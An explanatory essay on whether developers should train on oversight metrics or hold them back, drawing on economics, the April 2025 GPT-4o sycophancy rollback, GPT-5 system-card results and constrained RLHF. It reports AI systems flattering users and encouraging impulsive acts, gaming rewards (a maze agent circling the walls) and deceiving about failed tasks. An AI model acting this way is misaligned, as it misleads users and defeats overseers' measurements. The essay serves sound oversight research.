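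Anthropic then revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and July 2026. Under the July version, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough that overall progress stays constant. In November Anthropic nevertheless declared that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the announcement from a securities filing.

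Both companies declared that they had reached a threshold after a period of revising their rules. This is some evidence that they don't revise thresholds only to avoid crossing them, though it is weaker because they had already made the consequences of crossing less burdensome. A metric meant to bind a developer needs a fixed consequence as well as a fixed number. Anthropic has a rule of this kind for its published safety goals, which it says it will strive not to make less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them, though the word "strive" gives it a lot of discretion.

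### Scoring both systems with both metrics

The main reply to these objections is that a developer can revise a metric and keep the comparison. When the metric changes, the developer scores both the old system and the new one with both the old metric and the new one. Suppose a company does this for a coding assistant and gets these results:

| | Old system | New system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
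| Old metric | 90 | 94 | +4 |
| New metric | 84 | 83 | −1 |

A changelog that recorded only the last score under the old metric and the first under the new one would show 90 and 83, an apparent fall of seven points. The other two scores explain it:

$$83 - 90 = (84 - 90) + (83 - 84) = -6 - 1$$

Six of the seven points come from the new metric, which is harder on the old system too, and only one comes from the change in the system. The old metric alone would show a gain of four points.

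The split also depends on the order of the steps. Changing the system first and the metric second gives (94 − 90) + (83 − 94), or a gain of four from the system and a loss of eleven from the metric. Both sums are correct. The figures of six and one measure only how much the system changed as judged by the new metric. A developer should therefore publish all four scores and let readers compare them along each row.

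Small differences may also be noise. If each score is the percentage of 1,000 tasks solved, and the two systems attempt separate samples of tasks, the one-point fall has a margin of error of about three points either way. The four-point gain exceeds its margin of about two and a half points. Giving both systems the same tasks usually makes the comparison more precise.

The method requires the old system to still run with its original weights, prompts, filters and tools. The old metric must also still work, which is difficult if an AI model did the scoring and its maker has since withdrawn it. Collecting comparable user votes is harder still, because the company has to show both versions to similar users at the same time. Sometimes one of the four scores can't exist. For example, a chatbot without a memory can't be scored on how often it brings up stored personal details where they don't belong,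 so that metric has to start a new series.

The equivalent for a safety standard is to assess the same safeguards against both the old and new wording. Anthropic could have done this in May 2025 by stating whether its defences met the standard as it stood on 13 May. If they did, Greenblatt would have had much less reason to be suspicious of the timing. If not, readers could have judged Anthropic's reasons for the revision knowing exactly what it had allowed.

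Four scores can't show which metric is right. Suppose the coding assistant's old metric contained only short tasks, and the new one gives equal weight to short and long tasks. The scores then imply that the update raised performance on short tasks from 90 to 94 and lowered it on long ones from 78 to 72. If long tasks have a weight of $w$, the overall change is

$$4(1 - w) - 6w = 4 - 10w$$

The update is an improvement if $w$ is below 0.4 and a setback if it is above. Usage records can show what share of tasks are long, but the right weight also depends on what the developer and its users care about, since a failed long task may waste a whole day and a failed short one only a minute. A developer that picks $w$ after seeing the scores can make the update look good by choosing any value below 0.4, and can probably find a reason for that choice. The developer should therefore choose the new metric,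 including its weights, before scoring the new system.

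## The case for keeping oversight metrics out of training

Choosing a metric before seeing any scores stops a developer from tailoring it to the system, but training can still optimise the system for that metric. Training reinforces whatever behaviour earns reward, so a rising reward shows that training is working, but not that the target is a good one. To find a flaw in the target, the developer needs a measurement that the flaw doesn't also raise.

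Gilbert and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that is supposed to get through a maze. At each step $t$ its reward is

$$r_t = -\lVert x_t - x_d \rVert^2$$

where $x_t$ is its position and $x_d$ is the goal. Three metres from the goal it scores −9, and one metre away it scores −1. The program learns to go around the outside of the maze. Its rewards look like a success, whereas a record of how much of its route lay inside the walls would expose the trick. The designers could add that record to the reward, and this might well fix the problem. But the program could then learn to pace up and down the first corridor, and they would need another measurement to notice. However many measurements go into the reward, at least one useful one has to stay out.

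This is why they want documentation to include rich measurements of behaviour outside the reward, a point for which they thank the researcher Dylan Hadfield-Menell. They also discuss ablation studies, in which designers remove one part of the reward and see how behaviour changes. A chatbot's developer could train one version with users' votes in the reward and another without them. The version trained on votes would probably get better votes, even if it had only learned to flatter. It would be more useful to compare how often each version agrees with a user who is wrong.

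The argument applies mainly to rising scores, because the developer can't tell whether the system has improved or has found a weakness in the measurement. A score that falls even though training pushes it up is still a clear warning. Researchers have begun to test how quickly training makes a measure unreliable, in experiments on models' written reasoning.

### Paying workers for what an employer can measure

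In economics, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a version of this problem in which an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

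In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures with some error, and higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. The school pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of $\alpha$ for each point on the test. The teacher chooses how much effort to put into each task, given the bonus and the personal cost $C$ of the effort. The school anticipates this and sets the bonus at

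$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ describe how quickly the cost of adding each kind of effort rises as the teacher does more of it, and $C_{12}$ describes how much effort on one task raises the cost of adding effort to the other. The denominator accounts for risk and grows with the error in the test, $\sigma^2$, and the teacher's dislike of uncertain pay, $r$.

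If the test is perfectly accurate, the denominator is 1 and the best bonus equals the numerator. The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is how much effort on thinking the teacher gives up for each extra unit of effort on basic skills. If a school values a unit of basic skills at $10 and a unit of thinking at $12, and the teacher drops half a unit of thinking for each unit of basic skills gained, the best bonus is 10 − 12 × 0.5, or $4. If thinking is worth $20 instead, the best bonus is zero, even though the school values basic skills and can measure them perfectly.

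Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a building contractor gives an even stronger result. A homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but can't measure care or helpful advice. If the job is worthless without any care, and the contractor can move effort freely between the two, any bonus for speed will lead the contractor to put all their effort into speed, so the best contract is a fixed fee. Some evidence suggests that companies behave this way. Studies of the electronics industry, which they cite, found that difficulty in measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a company employed its own salespeople instead of using independent representatives.

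Thumbs-up votes resemble the test scores. They are easy to count, and rewarding them strongly can reduce a model's candour, which is much harder to measure. The comparison is imperfect, though, because reinforcement learning has no fixed fee. The fixed fee works because the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus. The nearest equivalent in reinforcement learning is to give votes a small weight in the reward or to stop training on them sooner.

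The model also doesn't support separation in every case. If the school found an accurate test of thinking, it should pay teachers for results on that too. By the same reasoning, a developer with an accurate measure of candour should train on it. The case for keeping the measure out of training also assumes that the measure has errors and that a reward would lead the system to exploit them. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a real example in a footnote, in which a school caught a teacher in South Carolina in 1989 giving students the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating. Her students' scores were then a poor measure of what they had learned.

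### Ways to protect a metric

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) describes four reasons why metrics fail under pressure, and all four can apply to users' votes on a chatbot.

The first problem is that a metric may correlate only loosely with the goal. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest people in the world are unlikely to be the best players. Similarly, the replies with the most votes are unlikely to be the best replies. The second problem, which can do more damage, is rewarding something that accompanies a goal without causing it. If a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more and starts grading them on the number of questions, they will ask many pointless ones. Third, people tend to measure what is easy to measure, such as votes. Finally, the goal itself may be confused. Some users want comfort and others want criticism, and a single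 approval rate can't represent both.

Manheim's remedies all have weaknesses. The table applies them to a chatbot.

| Remedy | Possible use | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use several metrics | Combine votes with expert ratings and a test of facts | One trick may raise all of them |
| Keep a metric secret | Hide a sycophancy test from the team that trains the model | People work out what it contains |
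| Choose part of it afterwards | Write the test questions once training has finished | The person choosing may favour one result |
| Randomise | Draw the behaviours to test from a long list | The draw may miss the most important ones |
| Use human judgement | Have experienced testers talk to the model | It is costly, and people can be won over |
| Set a limit instead of a maximum | Require sycophancy below 5% and give no credit for going lower | Teams may aim for the limit and stop there |
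| Use it only for diagnosis | Investigate when the score worsens | Someone may later turn it into a target |

An employee has to hear about a metric or guess it before adapting to it, but a model can adapt to a metric simply because training rewards it. Leaving an oversight metric out of the reward keeps training from directly adapting the model to it. Developers can still indirectly adapt the model to the metric if they use it to choose between versions.

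Part of a metric can be chosen after training and still follow the advice to fix metrics in advance. An independent group can write new questions once training ends, so the model can't have learned them, and finish before anyone sees a score, so the developer can't choose flattering ones. Manheim likewise suggests that someone not directly involved make the choice.

The last remedy, diagnostic use, is closest to what Gilbert and colleagues mean by an oversight metric. Manheim suggests, for example, using a performance measure to find out which employees need help, not to decide who gets a bonus. He also gives an example of how this can go wrong. Researchers found the UK's phonics check for young children useful for identifying those at risk of reading difficulties, but the government soon used it to grade teachers and schools. A measure that a developer labels "oversight" in a document could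 be repurposed in the same way unless somebody enforces the limit on its use.

### How a flattering model passed OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows what can happen when a company uses the same kind of evidence to train a model and to approve it. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback and memory, more recent data, and a reward signal based on users' votes. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

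The finished model then went through four kinds of checks. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. Safety evaluations could block a release, but they focused on harm by malicious users and on some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Finally, experienced staff tried the model themselves, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

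None of the checks before release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it, and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. The company had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back a model with good scores. It released the model, citing positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

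*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes the choice in more detail. Engineers had built many candidates and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH won the A/B tests. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users excessively.

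The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the team discussed the problem without recording it as a formal test result. In that case, the people making the decision weighed precise numbers against a vague objection, although the colleagues who objected could have told them what was wrong.

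OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem. Users soon complained that the chatbot's praise was absurd. When one jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, it replied that the idea had potential. The model could also validate people's doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

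That version also had problems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it dated from late March and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. It could measure those skills well enough to see how much it would lose with a longer rollback, but it had no comparable measurement of the flattery that remained.

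### Why users' approval couldn't settle the question

Votes in the A/B test were a poor check on a model that had trained on votes. If flattery earns thumbs-up, it raises both the reward during training and approval in the test. For example, a new version might gain six points of approval through flattery and lose two because its advice is worse. The test would show a gain of four points, the same as if the version had gained four points by being more helpful.

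Even a metric outside the reward can have this weakness. OpenAI hasn't said that it trained the model on how often people returned, but flattery can also make people return more often. The company chose HH partly because people returned to it more often, so return visits also served as a performance metric. An oversight metric has to stay out of training and also respond differently from the reward when the suspected problem occurs.

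One way to get such a metric is to have someone other than the user rate the answers. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the researcher John Schulman's view that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. A stranger reading the conversation about the cereal café has no personal interest in hearing that the café is a good idea. Delaying the rating also helps. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Someone who enjoyed being encouraged to quit a job might rate that encouragement differently a month later.

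Lambert thinks OpenAI made its training more complex faster than it improved its evaluations. He rejects the theory that the company made ChatGPT flattering on purpose, though he says it is common among his colleagues. He thinks researchers with hundreds of good measurements easily come to believe that they have measured everything important. This explanation fits OpenAI's account, but the employees described return visits as a measure of success, which suggests that commercial goals affected which measurements counted.

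The episode is weaker evidence for keeping a sycophancy test out of training. OpenAI had no such test in its release process, so it never had to decide whether to train on one. Its primary reward signal had also been limiting sycophancy until the votes weakened that signal's influence, which suggests that rewards can reduce sycophancy as well as cause it.

### OpenAI's later work on sycophancy

OpenAI promised in May 2025 to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. Three months later it went further and trained on the measure. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. It then reported these results, in which lower scores are better:

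| Model | Sycophancy score on prepared conversations | Change in real conversations compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 | – |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 | 69% less for free users, 75% less for paying users |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 | Not reported |

The fast version's sycophancy score on prepared conversations was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. Sycophancy fell by a similar amount in real conversations, so the model probably hadn't merely adapted to the prepared ones. But OpenAI doesn't say whether the scoring method that supplied the reward also produced these results. If it did, both results would leave out any kind of flattery that the method missed. OpenAI reports that human reviewers agreed with its automated grader of factual claims 75% of the time, but it gives no such figure for sycophancy.

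Tests that OpenAI didn't control offer some support for the improvement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media, a non-profit, and psychiatrists at Stanford University found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. The tests measured a related ability, not sycophancy itself.

In October 2025 OpenAI updated the model again with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of mental health conversations and of deception, but none of its headings on safety, health or alignment mentions sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for it under another name or without a separate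 section. A regular score on a fixed test would make it much easier to see whether the improvement has lasted.

### Giving an oversight metric the power to block a release

One objection to separation is that people can ignore a metric that has no part in training. Unlike a reward, which changes the model automatically, an oversight metric has no effect until someone acts on it. In April 2025, OpenAI released a model despite a correct warning from testers. Besides keeping oversight metrics out of training, developers therefore need a rule that a bad result blocks the launch.

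OpenAI accepted much of this after the rollback. It had previously used tests of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, not to block releases. It promised to treat these and other behaviour problems, including those of personality, as reasons to block a launch, based on imperfect measurements or testers' judgement, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain models earlier and give direct feedback.

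Such a promise still leaves a lot of discretion. In a new and harder safety test, the fast version of GPT-5 did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI released the model and promised improvements, noting that another of its models had a similar score on threatening hate speech and that its reviewers considered the sexual exploitation failures to be of low severity. These may be good reasons, but a rule written beforehand would have made it clearer whether they were sufficient.

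Testers' impressions could have such a rule too. Six testers might each hold 20 conversations with a new model, with half of those conversations about a bad plan or a false belief, and then pass or fail it. Two fails would block the release, and anyone who overruled the block would have to give written reasons. A manager couldn't dismiss a failing grade as easily as a remark in a meeting.

A gate does put some pressure on the metric. A team whose model fails will change it and try again, and a bad version may eventually pass by luck. If each bad version has a 5% chance of passing and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Using new conversations for every attempt prevents the team from fitting the model to the old ones, but a bad version can still pass by luck, so the developer should also limit the number of attempts and record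 the failures. A gate still exerts less pressure than a reward, because scoring above the pass mark brings no further benefit.

It also matters who can waive a failed test. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer does best to put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. At OpenAI, that would mean keeping decisions about sycophancy away from people with usage targets. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A manager with that goal has a reason to waive a failed sycophancy test, much as a teacher paid by test scores has a reason to neglect what the tests don't measure.

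## The case for training on safety measures directly

A launch gate can keep a harmful version of a chatbot away from users, but improving the next version requires changing the training. Supporters of training on safety measures think developers should do so from the start. A developer that can measure harmful replies well enough to block a release can probably measure them well enough to include them in the reward. If the developer only monitors a harm, it may persist from one version to the next.

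Leaving a harm out of the reward also gives the system no reason to avoid it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and so will probably knock over a vase in its way. Its designers never decided that the vase was worthless, but the reward gives it a value of zero, so saving even a tiny amount of time outweighs keeping it intact.

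In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a designer who cares about several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources, but rewards the AI system for only some of them. They prove that if the system settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its lowest possible value.

Their example is a recommender system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the reward counts only revenue and engagement, and the values start at 1, 1, 7 and 7 (invented numbers), for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises until it reaches 20, when all four values are 5. After that, further shifts raise the reward but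 lower the total. Training ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, if that is their minimum. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

In the model, designers can avoid this with a reward that covers every attribute or by revising the reward periodically. The theorem gives weaker support for adding a single safety measure, because anything that measure misses still has no effect on the reward. The theorem also assumes that the attributes trade off against each other, but a chatbot that becomes more truthful may also become more helpful.

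### When a better model is worth a worse test

Supporters of separation reply that training on a test ruins it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, illustrates this with numbers. Suppose only 10% of a developer's training methods produce an aligned AI, one that pursues the aims its developer intended. A test passes 90% of aligned AIs and 10% of misaligned ones, so out of 100 AIs, nine aligned and nine misaligned pass. If the developer saves the test for the end and discards every AI that fails, one that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer trains on the test and the misaligned AIs merely learn to pass it, the chance is only 10%.

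*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a response on the same site, objects that training on the test may also change how many AIs are aligned. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds}(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})} \times \text{odds}(\text{aligned})$$

If developers hold the test back from training, the odds that an AI that passes is aligned are 9 × 1/9, or even. If training on the test makes it useless, the fraction falls from 9 to 1, and training on it is better only if doing so raises the share of aligned AIs from 10% to more than 50%. If the fraction falls only to 3, any share above 25% is enough.

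Discarding failures is also expensive. Only 18 of the 100 AIs pass, so the developer has to train between five and six, on average, to get one that does. In the response's example, each training run costs $10 billion. A developer that can afford only one run may gain more from a better chance of success than from a test that accurately identifies a failure.

Nobody knows how much training on a safety measure reduces the harmful behaviour in real systems, or how much it damages the test for that behaviour. Both probably differ from one harm to another. For a habit such as flattery, the reduction may well outweigh the damage to the test. With deliberate deception, there is a greater danger that the model learns to hide the behaviour.

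### Reward models and evaluation metrics

Developers who want to train on safety need a good measure of it, and one may already exist among evaluation metrics. The reward in training often comes from a reward model, a program that scores replies, and many evaluation metrics use similar programs to score finished systems. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that researchers working on reward models and those working on evaluation metrics are both trying to predict how people would judge a text, and that they repeat each other's mistakes because they rarely read each other's work.

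Gehrmann, a researcher at Bloomberg, collected up to 300 papers a year from each field for 2021 to 2025. Fewer than 10% of their citations were to papers in the other field, while almost 40% of the citations in papers on reward models were to other work on reward models. He sorted the cited papers by keywords such as "metric" and "reward", so the percentages are rough.

He also ran two small experiments to show what researchers might be missing. One used a benchmark that tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two translations. Its creators had concluded that hard examples needed more sophisticated methods, but they hadn't tried any of the metrics that translation researchers use. Gehrmann tried CometKiwi, a metric from 2022 that is much smaller than the language models it was compared with. The table shows how often each picked the better translation on the hard examples.

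| Translation | CometKiwi | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 86% | 80% | 79% |
| English to German | 68% | 61% | 69% |
| German to English | 59% | 71% | 62% |
| Chinese to English | 59% | 77% | 76% |

CometKiwi was the best or nearly the best at evaluating translations out of English and the worst at evaluating translations into English. In the other experiment, programs evaluated whether an article supported a summary of it. A specialised metric's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, compared with at most 0.50 for general language models. However, the metric had an advantage because its developers had trained it on judgements from the same collection.

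Gehrmann didn't use either metric to train a system, so his experiments don't show that a better metric makes a better reward. But his history of the field gives some evidence that it can. Researchers once rewarded text generators for using the same words as a reference text, which produced relevant words in clumsy sentences. Rewards based on similarity of meaning greatly reduced the problem.

Despite the title of his paper, Gehrmann recommends that the fields share methods and test their programs on each other's benchmarks, not that they merge. He cites Goodhart's law as a reason not to use a reward model in place of an evaluation metric. His argument therefore supports building a safety reward as carefully as a metric, but not training on the same metric that is later used to evaluate the result.

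### Training with a limit on harm

A developer that adds safety to the reward has to decide how much weight to give it. With too little weight the model stays harmful, and with too much it refuses harmless requests. Constrained training lets the developer set a limit on harm instead. In the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the goal is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c] \le d$$

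where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $r$ is the reward for helpfulness, $c$ is the cost (the measured harm of a reply) and $d$ is the limit on the average cost. Training raises $r - \lambda(c - d)$, where $\lambda$ is a penalty weight that changes as training proceeds. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common rule for updating it:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\; \lambda + \alpha(\bar{c} - d))$$

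Here $\bar{c}$ is the average cost in the latest round and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty weight rises while harm is above the limit and falls while harm is below it.

Suppose a chatbot's developer scores helpfulness and harm from 0 to 10, sets a limit of 2 on average harm, and starts with $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$. The chatbot can give a detailed reply to a risky question (helpfulness 8, harm 4) or a cautious one (helpfulness 5, harm 2). The table shows each reply's helpfulness minus the penalty weight $\lambda$ times its harm, leaving out $\lambda d$ because it is the same for both replies.

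| Round | Average harm | New penalty weight | Detailed reply | Cautious reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

From round 2, training favours the cautious reply. After round 4, the penalty has fallen so far that training favours the detailed reply again, and harm may rise. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the method can oscillate in this way and describes refinements that dampen the swings.

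In *Safe RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied constrained training to a language model. Crowdworkers ranked replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, because a full answer to a question about becoming a serial killer is both more helpful and more harmful than a refusal. One program learned to predict helpfulness and another to predict harm. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful replies to the test prompts had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also found the model more helpful. Adjusting the penalty weight on harm during training wasn't the only cause, since each round brought new human labels and later rounds added prompts written to provoke harmful replies. But they also tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjusted weight.

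A limit on the average can hide rare but serious failures. If nine replies in ten have a harm score of 1 and the tenth has a score of 10, the average is 1.9, which is within the limit of 2. Dai and colleagues first wrote the limit to cover every reply, but settled for limiting the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the stricter version. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a later method, HC-RLHF, that replaces the limit on the average with a guarantee of safety at high statistical confidence.

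The limit also applies only to measured harm, which may be lower than the real harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) found that cost models of the kind in Safe RLHF underestimate costs when one accident tends to lead to others. In a simulated robot task with a cost limit of 20, training brought the estimated cost within the limit, but the true cost was 26.97. With the same method, the true cost exceeded the limit in five of six robot tasks. The paper's alternative assigns higher costs to unsafe behaviour and uses new human labels to correct its estimates during training. It kept the true cost within the limit in all six tasks.

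They also compared training methods on a small language model with about a billion weights, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. A model trained on reward alone won 60.7% of comparisons on harmlessness, against 76.5% with Safe RLHF and 82.1% with their method. Both constrained methods also scored higher on helpfulness. The experiment was preliminary and the model was small, but the result is direct evidence that training on a measure of harm can reduce harm as judged by a different program.

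*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a simpler formula that OpenAI used to train GPT-5. The reward is $h \times s$, where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, each from 0 to 1. A dangerous reply with $s = 0$ gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal might get 0.1, and a refusal that offers safe alternatives 0.5. In a controlled comparison, human reviewers found a model trained this way about as safe as one trained mainly to refuse (90% of replies were safe, against 87%). They preferred its replies for helpfulness in 53% of cases and the other model's in 30%. Both models had safety training, so the result is evidence about how to reward safety but doesn't show whether to reward it at all.

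### Training on one measure and holding back another

Li and colleagues could tell that the robot was exceeding the limit because their simulator recorded the true cost. No such record exists for a chatbot's replies, so the developer can measure a harm in two independent ways, train on one measure, and hold back the other as an oversight metric.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes an experiment on medical questions in which a model's training score rose to 72%. Its score on a separate medical test, held back from training, peaked at 31.2% about 240 steps in and then declined. A developer who saw only the training score would have continued to step 600 and ended up with a worse model.

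The measure held back from training has to differ enough from the training tasks. To reduce deception, OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 tasks it couldn't complete and rewarded it for admitting this. Its deception rate was 11% when browsing tools were broken, compared with 61% for the earlier model o3, and 9% when an image was missing, compared with 87% for o3. Both tests closely resemble the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, a published benchmark that includes unanswerable questions, GPT-5 answered when it should have declined in 47% of cases, compared with 56% for o3. The models differ in other ways too, but the tests closest to the training show much larger improvements.

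Independence means that the two measures make different mistakes. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 harmful replies in a test and the grader used for training catches 900 of them. If training eliminates those 900, the remaining 100 are the ones this grader misses. A held-back grader that also catches 90% of harmful replies, but makes unrelated mistakes, will find about 90 of them. If it makes mostly the same mistakes as the training grader, it may find only 20, and the developer will think the chatbot is much safer than it is. A grader's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its value as a check.

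Training two graders on different examples isn't enough to make them independent. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that reward models make correlated errors if they share pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. The held-back grader should therefore be either human or built on a different underlying model, and it should have different questions and labels. It also needs a separately written definition of harm, because two graders that follow the same policy will both miss whatever the policy omits. Yuan and colleagues did some of this by asking human reviewers to judge safety without showing them OpenAI's policy.

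A developer can check whether two safety measures share blind spots by training a disposable copy of the model against one, holding the other back, and having people look for the harm that remains. If the held-back measure now catches a much smaller share of harmful replies than before, the two measures aren't independent enough.

### How a held-back measure wears out

Even a measure that never enters the reward becomes less reliable each time the developer uses it to make a choice. Suppose a developer compares 20 versions of a chatbot on the same 400 held-back prompts, and every version has a true harmful-reply rate of 5%. The measured rates will vary by chance by about one percentage point either way, and the best of the 20 will probably score around 3%. If the developer releases that version and reports its score, the score will overstate the chatbot's safety.

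New prompts would expose this error, because the winning version was only lucky on the old ones. They wouldn't help if it won because the grader misses the kind of harmful reply it gives, and the developer would then need a different grader. According to the essay in favour of holding tests back, repeated use can indeed fit a system to a test, but this is much less of a problem than training on it.

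Developers also make a measure less informative when they act on its results. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines on the held-back test, the team will probably add examples about medicines to the training. The next score will then partly reflect how well the team fixed the cases it had seen, and the rest of the chatbot's advice may be no safer.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checking repeatedly, on a fixed reference set, whether the training score still tracks an independent measure of quality. A weakening relationship is a warning even if the system still passes its tests. But each check uses up some of the independent judgements, so a developer has to ration them, for example by dividing 1,200 held-back prompts into six sets of 200 and using a new set for each release. Smaller sets give less precise estimates. For a chatbot that gives harmful replies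 5% of the time, 200 prompts leave a margin of error of about three percentage points, compared with 1.2 for all 1,200.

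## Whether training on an oversight measure makes it unreliable

A held-back measure stays reliable for longer when developers use it sparingly, but they may still want to include it in the reward, where it could do more good. A short calculation shows how training on the measure can improve a system and also make the measure unreliable.

Let $V$ be a system's true quality, which nobody can observe. The developer trains on a target $P = V + E$ and watches an oversight measure $O = V + F$, where $E$ and $F$ are errors. $V$, $E$ and $F$ are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Training amounts to picking a system with a high score on the target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the quality the developer can then expect. In this case it is

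$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid P = p] = p \times \frac{\text{Var}(V)}{\text{Var}(V) + \text{Var}(E)}$$

A system with $P = 3$ has an expected quality of 3 × 1/2, or 1.5. The rest of its score comes from favorable error. That error doesn't carry over to $F$, so the expected value of $O$ is also 1.5, which gives the developer an accurate estimate of the system's quality.

Suppose the developer selects on the average of $P$ and $O$ instead. The two errors partly cancel, so the average predicts quality better than $P$ alone. A score of 3 on $P$ is 2.12 standard deviations above the mean, and selecting equally hard on the average gives a score of 2.60. Quality accounts for two-thirds of that, so the expected $V$ rises to 1.73. But the expected $O$ is now 2.60, because the developer has also selected for a high $F$.

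Holding $O$ back doesn't guarantee that it is accurate either, because $P$ and $O$ may share some errors. Flattery, for example, raised both GPT-4o's reward and its results in A/B tests. If the errors $E$ and $F$ have a correlation of 0.5, selecting on $P$ alone gives an expected $O$ of 2.25 when $V$ is only 1.5.

| Errors in the two measures | Developer selects on | True quality | Oversight measure | Overstatement |
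|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $P$ alone | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Independent | Average of $P$ and $O$ | 1.73 | 2.60 | 0.87 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | $P$ alone | 1.50 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | Average of $P$ and $O$ | 1.60 | 2.81 | 1.20 |

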